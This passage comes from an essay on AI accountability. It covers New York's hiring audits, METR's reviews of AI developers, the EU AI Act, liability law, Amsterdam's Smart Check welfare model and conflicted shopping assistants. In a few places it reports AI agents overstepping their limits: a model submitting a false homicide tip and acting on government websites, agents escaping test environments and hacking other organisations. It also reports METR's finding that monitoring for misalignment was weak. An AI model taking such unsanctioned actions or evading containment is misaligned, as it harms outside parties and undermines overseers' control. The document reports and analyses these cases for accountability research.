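The incident still had consequences. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic added a further check to future tests, cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the incidents prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. The embarrassment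 also counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* quotes a police spokesman who said the department was informing the public ahead of Anthropic's report in the interests of "transparency and accountability".

So all six parts were present to some degree, and the company changed its behaviour. But Anthropic decided when to begin the process and chose most of the changes. A company that cared less about its reputation could have deleted the transcript. The murder victim's relatives and anyone in the neighbourhood who might have become a suspect had the most at stake, but they took part only through the police, whose statement mentioned "grieving families".

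A court can demand answers that a company doesn't want to give. The Pulse of NH reports that the nonprofit safety group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over an agent that allegedly entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI acknowledges a serious incident but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit".

### New York's hiring audits

Voluntary disclosure has weaknesses, so some legislators have made disclosure compulsory. New York City began enforcing one of the earliest such laws in July 2023. Employers that use software to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software in advance.

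The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most often selected group

If the software selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/40, or 0.6. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish it and continue using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected candidate could use the figure in a lawsuit.

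Few candidates have had the chance. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these numbers. The law covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit report is breaking the law, doesn't use such software, or has decided that its managers have enough say for the law not to apply.

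The city's consumer department has to enforce the law, and New York's State Comptroller audited its work in December 2025. The department had received two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints was bound to work poorly, because rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and employers who break the law are the least likely to tell them.

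Nearly every part of this arrangement failed. Employers could decide that they weren't the actor, the forum hardly checked on them, and the standard didn't distinguish good results from bad ones. The fines were $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, which a large company could ignore if nobody was counting violations.

Supporters of accountability can reply that this law was badly designed. A better one would require every employer to declare whether it uses such software, and would give the department a reason to check. The Comptroller's audit was a form of accountability that worked, since the department had to explain its conduct to someone with access to its files. But New York's experience does show that requiring audits by law achieves little unless the forum has staff and a way to find out whom to question.

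### Inspectors inside the companies

The companies that build the most advanced models have begun allowing outside review. For example, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, reviews some of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models.

These reviews can change what a company says. In May 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's argument about the risk of models automating AI research. METR issued an original and an updated version, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the changes anticipated in the updated version.

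In October METR reviewed another argument. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

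That is a frank judgement by a forum that had seen evidence the public had not. The judgement has no automatic consequence, however, because Anthropic sets its own policy for managing these risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that the company can change the policy at any time, and concludes that "the central principle is trust". The policy promised only to work towards outside review of the risk reports.

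Anthropic and OpenAI have since given reviewers more access. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

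Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates METR's independence and power. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. The examiner's agency can also order the bank to change. METR can publish criticism, which matters to a company with a reputation for safety, but it can't force Anthropic to act.

Redactions also make accountability harder. METR spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic had a legitimate reason, because the details could help other developers move faster, and METR could still publish its overall conclusions. But METR acknowledged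 that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to the German version of its text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

This is a problem for Bryson's claim that accountability makes trust unnecessary. Readers of the report didn't have to trust Claude, and they no longer had to take Anthropic's word for everything, but they did have to trust METR. The public likewise has to trust any forum that sees evidence the public can't see or understand. Accountability is still an improvement, because people have to take less on trust, and the party they do trust has less reason to mislead them.

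The American government now wants more companies to use outside auditors. In September 2026, technology leaders signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves, which he called "morally binding". Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before there are standards to audit against.

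Nobody knows yet how well these audits will work. An informal obligation can be enough for accountability, and six large companies would be embarrassed to miss a White House deadline. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. American financial auditing had this weakness. In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $52 million, more than half for work other than auditing, and collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. Congress then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The agreement would be stronger if AI auditors also had to answer to someone other than their clients.

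### A regulator that can fine

The European Union can hold developers of general-purpose AI models to account without their consent. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from these developers, evaluate their models and restrict the models' sale. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

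The Commission has these powers, which METR lacks, but it had barely begun to use them by early December. It had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

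The companies may have a defence. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the companies hadn't meant these tests to reach the real world. If the defence succeeds, a developer could be less accountable when an agent breaks into a company's computers during a test than when the same agent does so after being sold, though the harm to the company would be much the same.

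The Commission's powers also depend on what the law requires. They apply to developers of general models, whose duties are mostly to document, test and secure those models. A welfare claimant who objects to how an office weighs her losses would need a different forum that applies a different standard.

### Whose standard does the forum apply?

Critics can object that accountability only postpones the question of whose values count, because a forum can't judge conduct without a standard, and somebody has to choose that standard.

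The hypothetical welfare office could have every part of an accountability relation and still not know which setting to use. Suppose it must answer to both an auditor who protects public money and an ombudsman who handles claimants' complaints. They have the same records and disagree only about values. The auditor counts only the staff time lost on a wrongful investigation, sets *w* at 1 and criticises the office if it uses setting 2. The ombudsman also counts the claimants' losses, sets *w* at 4 and criticises the office if it uses setting 1.

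A forum that applies a harsh standard can add to the harm. For years the Dutch tax authority demanded that thousands of parents repay all their childcare benefits, often because of small paperwork mistakes. Many parents appealed, but until 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required full repayment. The tax authority had explained itself to a forum, the court, which had judged it, and families still lost their homes. The government fell in January 2021 only after journalists, members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry asked whether the treatment was fair as well as lawful.

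China's rules for chatbots raise a similar difficulty. Companies are so strictly accountable to the state that a user who wants to read about the 1989 protests is worse off.

Supporters can accept all this and still think accountability helps, because a forum makes someone state a reason. An office that answers to nobody may never notice that it chose a value for *w*, but one that has to explain to an ombudsman why it set *w* at 1 must either defend ignoring the claimants' losses or change the figure. The Dutch case also shows why it helps to have several forums, since parliament could correct what the court had allowed. This fits LaCroix's view that institutions have to keep managing conflicts over values because engineers can't settle them permanently.

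Who belongs to the forum also matters. Cooper and colleagues argue that people harmed by someone's faulty action, or their representatives, deserve a place in it. If claimants can question the office themselves, they don't have to rely on an auditor to consider their missed rent. Choosing the forum's members means deciding whose interests count, and this has to happen before the accountability procedure begins. The accountability framing makes the question about values hard to avoid once there is a hearing, but it does little to ensure that the right people take part.

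### Harm with nobody to blame

Another objection is that some harm isn't anyone's fault. The kind of error that made a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon can also occur in medicine. A program that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases might mistake a brain tumour for meningitis because of a pattern in a scan that no person can see.

Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for a result only if they knew it was likely or should have found out. The developers of this program couldn't have predicted the mistake, and they hadn't neglected any investigation that would have revealed it, because nobody yet has a theory of which patterns cause such errors. The patient has suffered serious harm, but an honest forum might find that everyone acted properly.

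This doesn't excuse developers in general. Many errors are ordinary ones that careful testing would reveal. Developers also know that strange errors happen, even if they can't predict any particular one, so they can be at fault for selling a program to hospitals without warning the hospitals about such errors. But in some cases, the victim will look for a culprit when no one is to blame. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap".

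Some ethicists therefore propose compensating victims without first identifying someone to blame, while investigators still pursue anyone who acted badly. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries this way since 1974, and in exchange they mostly can't sue. The United States has a similar fund for people injured by vaccines, paid for by a small tax on each dose. A tax on medical AI could pay for the same kind of fund.

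The European Union's new product liability directive partly makes companies accountable for AI. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The rules on disclosure and presumption directly address the problem of records that only the company can read.

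They will not cover every strange error, though. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the program that missed the tumour is right more often than a good physician, the manufacturer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect better. The manufacturer may also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. Strange errors are almost exactly this kind of defect, so the patients who most need compensation without blame may not receive it.

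The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, physical or psychological injury, and loss of property or data. A claimant who misses a rent payment because software wrongly flagged her has suffered a purely financial loss, and a job applicant whom software rejects because of her sex has suffered discrimination. Both would have to rely on other laws.

Compensation without blame might also make companies careless, since a fund would pay for their mistakes. The usual remedy is to charge companies more if their products cause more harm, as insurers do. A more serious worry is that nobody would have to explain what went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who pays can lead them to overlook who is answerable. A patient may want to know why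 the program missed her tumour, and she could be compensated without ever finding out.

Compensating victims and investigating what went wrong can be handled separately. Air accident investigators look for the cause of a crash without assigning blame, partly so that pilots and engineers will speak openly, while the courts deal with compensation. AI could be handled the same way, with victims paid promptly and developers still required to open their records to an investigator. This would satisfy Bovens's definition of accountability, since an actor can owe a forum an explanation even if it turns out to have done nothing wrong.

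### Can accountability damage the work?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that more accountability is always better. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she criticised the targets and audits that British governments had imposed on schools, hospitals and universities.

O'Neill argued that a distant forum can't easily judge whether a teacher teaches well, so it chooses indicators that are easy to measure, and professionals then work towards those. They also have less time for pupils and patients because they spend time recording what they do, partly to protect themselves from complaints. This is meant to make them more accountable to the public, but in practice they answer to regulators and funders whose demands may conflict with good work. She compared such checking to pulling up plants too often to see how their roots are growing.

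The same thing could happen in the welfare office if caseworkers had to write a justification whenever they overruled the software, but not when they followed it. The rule would create an excellent record of human oversight, but it would also give a tired caseworker a reason to let a doubtful flag stand. An honest family would then face an investigation because the caseworker wanted to avoid 20 minutes of paperwork.

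AI companies can game measures too. An employer in New York could improve its impact ratio by choosing software that selects more women for interviews and then rejecting them in person. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports published with OpenAI's major launches and resigned in the autumn of 2026. Robinson argues that people need to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the culture of the companies. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that people determined to game a reasonable set of rules will always find a way.

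O'Neill recommended keeping accountability but making it "intelligent". Professionals would have some room to govern themselves, and informed, independent people with enough time and experience would judge their work. METR's reviews come closer to this than New York's ratios do. METR's staff can ask an engineer why a test is convincing, and can report that a conclusion is probably right but the reasons for it are weak, which no single indicator could show.

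But her argument is weaker against holding AI companies accountable than against the audits she had in mind. British doctors and teachers had professional bodies, long training and established standards before the auditors arrived. The companies that build advanced AI are young, compete intensely and largely write their own standards, so accountability has less good practice to disrupt. A safety culture is also hard for outsiders to see. The Philadelphia police could not assess Anthropic's, but they could ask why it had taken 72 days to find the tip.

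## How do the three approaches judge the same system?

The benefits office with two settings is imaginary, but Amsterdam built a real program for the same job. City staff began designing Smart Check ("Slimme Check" in Dutch) in 2019 to flag welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it in November 2023 after trying it on real applicants.

Outsiders rarely get to study such a system closely. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI in use at employment and welfare agencies. In Amsterdam, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and the city's documents. The city couldn't legally share individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and city staff ran them and returned the totals. In *Amsterdam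 spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required some trust and that the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results exactly.

### What the city built

A caseworker who finds an application suspicious can pass it to the city's investigators. They may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced, which may delay the money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review story.

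The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first look, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors in more of the cases they opened. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. People who receive too much have to pay it back, so an early check could help them avoid debt. The city forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

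Dutch authorities had a bad record with such software, and Amsterdam took precautions. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. The 15 inputs included applicants' assets and the number of addresses they had on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

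The city also assessed the system's effects on privacy and human rights. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a procedure in which one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

### A bias that changed direction

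The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. In 2022 the city ran it on about a year of recent applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

How large such a bias looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in four ways:

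| Measure, for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the percentage of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

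To do this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Nationality wasn't an input, but the reweighting weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and characteristics that non-Western applicants tend to share.

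Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and internal tests found it 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and full-time parents, who already did worse than other applicants, fell further behind. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because an imperfect model can't treat two groups equally on every measure if they differ in how often their applications deserve investigation.

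In mid-2023 the city began a live pilot in which the model scored nearly 1,600 applications and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose when it should have fallen, and the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed.

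The extra investigations probably happened because more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56. If half of the training cases deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. If only 7% of real applications deserve it, the starting odds fall from 1 to 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075, and the same evidence gives odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or roughly 0.1. An applicant just over the threshold would then have had only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the threshold doesn't so easily explain why the bias reversed.

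The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about wrongful flags is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' account, because if investigations become more common but no more accurate, more honest people are investigated. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on this point because it published the totals and code behind its analysis, while the city's page gives no figures. The city's caution about bias is reasonable, because with so few applications, some of the 22% difference between women and men could be chance.

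### The council that said no

The poor results did not surprise the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefits recipients, advocates and other representatives. It had told the city to stop in March 2022, two months before the city's tests showed the heavy bias against migrants. The council objected to treating applicants' age as a sign of risk and to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, it also thought processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

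The developers removed age and some other inputs and continued the project. In November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also recommended ending it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

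### Did the model deserve trust?

In early 2023 an assessor who asked whether Smart Check was accurate, fair and explainable would probably have approved it. It had outperformed the caseworkers in tests, the developers had corrected the bias they were looking for, and staff could see the reasons for each score. The city had also done some work on most of the seven European requirements for trustworthy AI.

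A few months later, the same assessor would have had to withdraw the approval on accuracy and fairness. That counts in favour of the trust approach, which gave the city a reason to keep testing after the good results. Rotterdam, which used a similar system, told Lighthouse Reports it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

The model's explainability helped less than the city hoped. Staff could see that an applicant's assets had raised a score, but finding out that the model makes more mistakes about women requires counting the mistakes, because an explanation of a single score can't show this.

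De Zwart pointed out that even counting has limits. A model might treat women and migrants fairly on average but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Dividing the pilot's 1,600 applications by sex, Dutch nationality and parenthood gives eight groups averaging 200 each, so a few more or fewer mistakes could make a group look badly treated or hide that it was.

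On the trust approach, the remedy is more work on the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. If the only problem was that Smart Check wasn't yet trustworthy, his request was sensible.

### Whose aims did it serve?

Value alignment focuses on what the developers trained the model to detect. Officials wanted to keep people out of debt, but the model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. An applicant who misunderstands the form may need help with it more than an investigation. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. Such an algorithm could serve very different people with much the same technology.

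The choice of fairness measure was also a choice of values. The figures for the first model imply that 53.0% of the Dutch and 40.3% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate. Suppose the developers had then succeeded completely, and the model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group:

- Chance of a flag for a blameless Dutch applicant: 15/53.0 = 28%
- Chance of a flag for a blameless non-Dutch applicant: 15/40.3 = 37%

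The two groups would have shared the burden equally, but an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been more likely to be wrongly investigated than an honest Dutch one. The difference between the groups might itself reflect prejudice in past investigations. The city had considered the harm to applicants when it chose this measure, which is more than many agencies do, but someone wrongly investigated might have preferred a different measure.

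The welfare department was the main principal. The applicants' representatives changed some of the model's inputs but not its task. The department wasn't entirely free either. A city spokesperson said the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". In LaCroix's terms, the problems were the objective, the conflict between principals, and the information that people had about the model.

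Someone who took this approach would have asked applicants what help they needed before choosing anything for a model to predict. But taxpayers also have a claim to be principals, and many of them want the city to check applications. Learning that the two groups want different things doesn't settle whose wishes the city should follow.

### Who could stop it?

The city was clearly the actor, and Groot Wassink had to answer for the project. It is less obvious who could hold him to account. The outside reviewers gave advice and approval. The Participation Council could object but not forbid anything, so in Bovens's terms it offered participation more than accountability. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the council with "valuable input" on the model's design and use, although the council's main advice had been to abandon the project.

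The elected city council had more power but heard about Smart Check late. Officials told its members in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing councillors instead of asking them to vote.

Even so, the prospect of answering to them mattered. Groot Wassink acted before anyone forced him to, and later told the council that he would have found a heavily biased pilot "very difficult to justify" and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. In the following months, councillors asked for a technical session on the model and the results, and on 17 April 2024 they agreed with his decision.

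The public register was a weaker check. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as "out of use" but still includes the claim that the model can judge applications better than a member of staff. The entry does not describe how the pilot ended.

Unlike an advisory council, a court can stop a system from being used. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. This was one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such a system on human rights grounds.

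Under the accountability approach, Amsterdam's city council should have voted before development began, and perhaps the Participation Council should have had the right to force a vote. The approach would also have required somebody to answer for the caseworkers. When the city tested the caseworkers' decisions, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that did badly in the pilot. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

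### A bad model or a bad idea?

Some opponents of Smart Check objected to its performance, saying it was biased, flagged too many people, and was no better than a caseworker. Others objected to its purpose because they thought the city shouldn't score welfare applicants at all.

Imagining a Smart Check that never made a mistake helps tell them apart. It would flag only applications that deserved investigation, so nobody could complain of bias or needless home visits. The Participation Council could still object that the city was processing everyone's personal data to find a few irregularities, and had never asked citizens whether they wanted this. De Zwart could still say the city was looking for the wrong people.

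The three approaches differ most over these remaining objections:

| Approach | What an assessor would notice | What the assessor could miss | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | The bias reversed, and the good test results didn't last | Whether the city should score applicants at all | Raise the limit, correct the bias and test again |
| Value alignment | The model looked for suspicious applications, though the city wanted to prevent debt | Who had the power to stop it | Choose the aim with applicants, and perhaps look for people who are missing out |
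| Accountability | Applicants' representatives had no veto, and elected councillors learned of the project late | Whether the aim was a good one | Hold a vote before development, and examine the caseworkers too |

The trust approach leaves some room for questions about a system's purpose. A human rights assessment can cover whether a system is necessary, and Amsterdam carried one out. But the project continued, and whether it survived after that depended largely on the test results.

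The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) wrote a blog post responding to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports' summary of the investigation. He would judge such a system by its outcomes, giving each good or bad result a value and comparing the total with that of the existing procedure. He would also compensate people whom the system misclassifies. The comparison helps correct the view that ending the pilot ended the unfairness. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, made a similar point when he said that the city had in effect decided to return to a process with its own biases.

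Gelman's comparison takes the purpose as given, though. If investigating applicants this way is wrong, using a model that does it slightly better than caseworkers is still wrong. Somebody also has to set the values, as in the invented office, and applicants might give a home visit a much worse score than officials would.

Groot Wassink stopped the project because of its performance, which left the question of its purpose open. IJmker complained that the city had never made a policy decision about how it viewed profiling or what it considered justified. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, has said that Amsterdam won't use AI to evaluate welfare applications again. But a future alderman with a less biased model could argue that the reason for stopping no longer applied.

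### From Smart Check to a general assistant

Smart Check had one task and one owner, and investigators could later verify whether a flag was right. A general-purpose assistant may write a poem, explain a tax form and book a flight. No single error rate covers all these tasks, and the assistant's developer can't list in advance everyone its answers will affect. The case therefore can't show whether the kind of testing that exposed Smart Check's bias would work for an assistant.

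Smart Check can't show much about users either. Applicants never talked to it, so it couldn't flatter them or persuade them of anything. Its aim also stayed the same for every application, whereas each user gives an assistant new aims, within limits set by the company that makes it and any business that deploys it.

Amsterdam was also an unusually good subject for the accountability approach. The journalists got the model through a public records request, and the alderman had to face an elected council. A private company that makes an assistant doesn't have to answer such requests or face a council, and few other cities would have been so open. Amsterdam also combined parts of all three approaches, so nobody can tell how any of them would have worked alone.

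A caseworker could now paste an application into a general assistant and ask whether anything looked suspicious. The applicant would face the same bank checks and home visits, but nobody at the city would have chosen a limit of 0.56 or counted the wrongful flags by nationality. Unless the caseworker mentioned using the assistant, the city council would not know to ask about it.

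## Can one approach contain the other two?

Amsterdam used parts of all three approaches without deciding how they fit together. Some researchers have tried to combine the approaches in a single account, usually for AI assistants, which talk to their users and increasingly act on their behalf.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, ask when a user has good reason to trust an assistant. All six worked for Google, which sells assistants, but their account demands a good deal from companies like Google. They argue that a user's trust has two targets, the assistant and its developer, and that each needs both competence and alignment:

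| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It acts in line with the user's values and interests |
| Developer | It knows how to build an assistant that works | It has the skill, motives and commitments to build one that serves users |

An assistant can fail its user even if the developer means well. If a company trained a medical assistant on an online forum where amateurs swap remedies, its advice might be convincing but dangerous. An assistant can also fail its user by doing exactly what the developer wants. A user may think of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her taste, when its designers have made it favour hotels that paid for access to her.

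Users can't see most of this for themselves, so Manzini and colleagues want evidence from three levels:

- Design: the developer tests the assistant before and after release, including how people behave when they use it.
- Company practice: the developer publishes its commitments and has a separate team test the product.
- Outside governance: regulators, auditors and professional bodies check the company's work and give users a way to seek redress.

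They think design isn't enough because nobody can foresee everything users will ask of an assistant, or what will happen when many assistants compete. Good company practice isn't enough either, because a company also has to make money and may have legitimate reasons to keep some of its tests secret.

This account therefore makes trustworthiness the goal. Alignment is part of what it means to deserve trust, and accountability helps to supply the evidence.

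### An assistant that earns from sellers

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to choose a vacuum cleaner, and the developer earns a commission from whichever seller gets the sale. The assistant ranks the cleaners with this formula:

Score = benefit to the buyer + *k* × commission

The benefit is what a cleaner is worth to her minus its price, and *k* is the weight the developer gives to its own income.

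| | Benefit to the buyer | Commission | Score if *k* = 0 | Score if *k* = 0.5 | Score if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner A | $60 | $2 | 60 | 61 | 64 |
| Cleaner B | $50 | $12 | 50 | 56 | 74 |

The assistant recommends A if *k* is below 1 and B if *k* is above 1. At *k* = 2, the buyer loses $10 and the developer gains $10. She is unlikely to notice the loss, because B is a decent cleaner and everything the assistant told her about it may be true. Both the assistant and the developer are competent, but neither is aligned with her.

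Evidence from all three levels would help. The developer could rerun thousands of requests with every commission set to zero and count how many recommendations change. It could also publish *k*, and an outside auditor could check that the assistant uses the published value. A real developer might never have written down a value, because a model trained to increase revenue can learn to favour B without explicit instructions. Rerunning the requests would still reveal the bias.

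Telling the buyer about the commission would help less. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* describes a Princeton University experiment in which 2,012 people each chose a book from a catalogue where one title in five was secretly sponsored. Persuasion by a language model nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book, to 61%. Labelling those books as sponsored reduced that share only to 55.5%. People also found the persuasive chatbots more satisfying than an ordinary search.

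In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that covers this situation. According to PYMNTS's *EU Targets AI Shopping Agents in Digital Consumer Overhaul*, users would have to approve individual purchases when the agent's provider is paid to propose the deal. This would stop an agent from buying B without the user's approval. But the same agent would have just recommended the purchase, and the Princeton result suggests that many people would approve it.

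### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would deal with the commission more directly by making the developer a fiduciary. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or lawyer, who has power over another person's affairs and must use it in that person's interest.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers take on this role when they design an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for its user, and she comes to rely on it over months. He derives four duties, which apply to the vacuum cleaners as follows:

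- Loyalty: the developer must not let its commission shape the advice at her expense.
- Care: it must look for harm that she can't see, such as thousands of slightly bad recommendations.
- Candour: it must tell her about the commission, and about any important change to the assistant.
- Good faith: it must not wait until she relies on the assistant and then raise *k* to make more money.

On Lange's account, a developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. At *k* = 0.5 the buyer still gets A, the better cleaner for her, but the developer has let its own income influence its judgement. A trustee who puts a client's money into a business she partly owns does wrong in the same way, even if the business thrives. This helps enforcement, because an investigator wouldn't have to prove that a particular buyer would have been happier with another cleaner.

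Fiduciaries must eliminate a conflict of interest if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect their judgement, and if that also fails they must stop the activity. The developer could eliminate its conflict by charging users instead of sellers. It might try to neutralise the conflict by charging every seller the same $7, which would add the same amount to both scores and leave A ahead at any value of *k*. This flat fee would make the assistant fair between sellers, but the developer would still have a reason to sell the buyer something. Suppose repairing her old cleaner would benefit her by $65. Repair earns no commission, so the assistant would recommend buying A whenever 60 + 7*k* is more than 65, or *k* is above about 0.71.

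Lange thinks neutralising the conflict is especially hard for AI. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but developers often train an assistant on measures of the engagement that earns them money.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, notes that chatbots currently owe their users no fiduciary duty. Companies' published rules for their models also rank the company above the user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a company can breach the duty of loyalty by secretly giving an agent instructions that conflict with the user's, even if the user gets an acceptable product.

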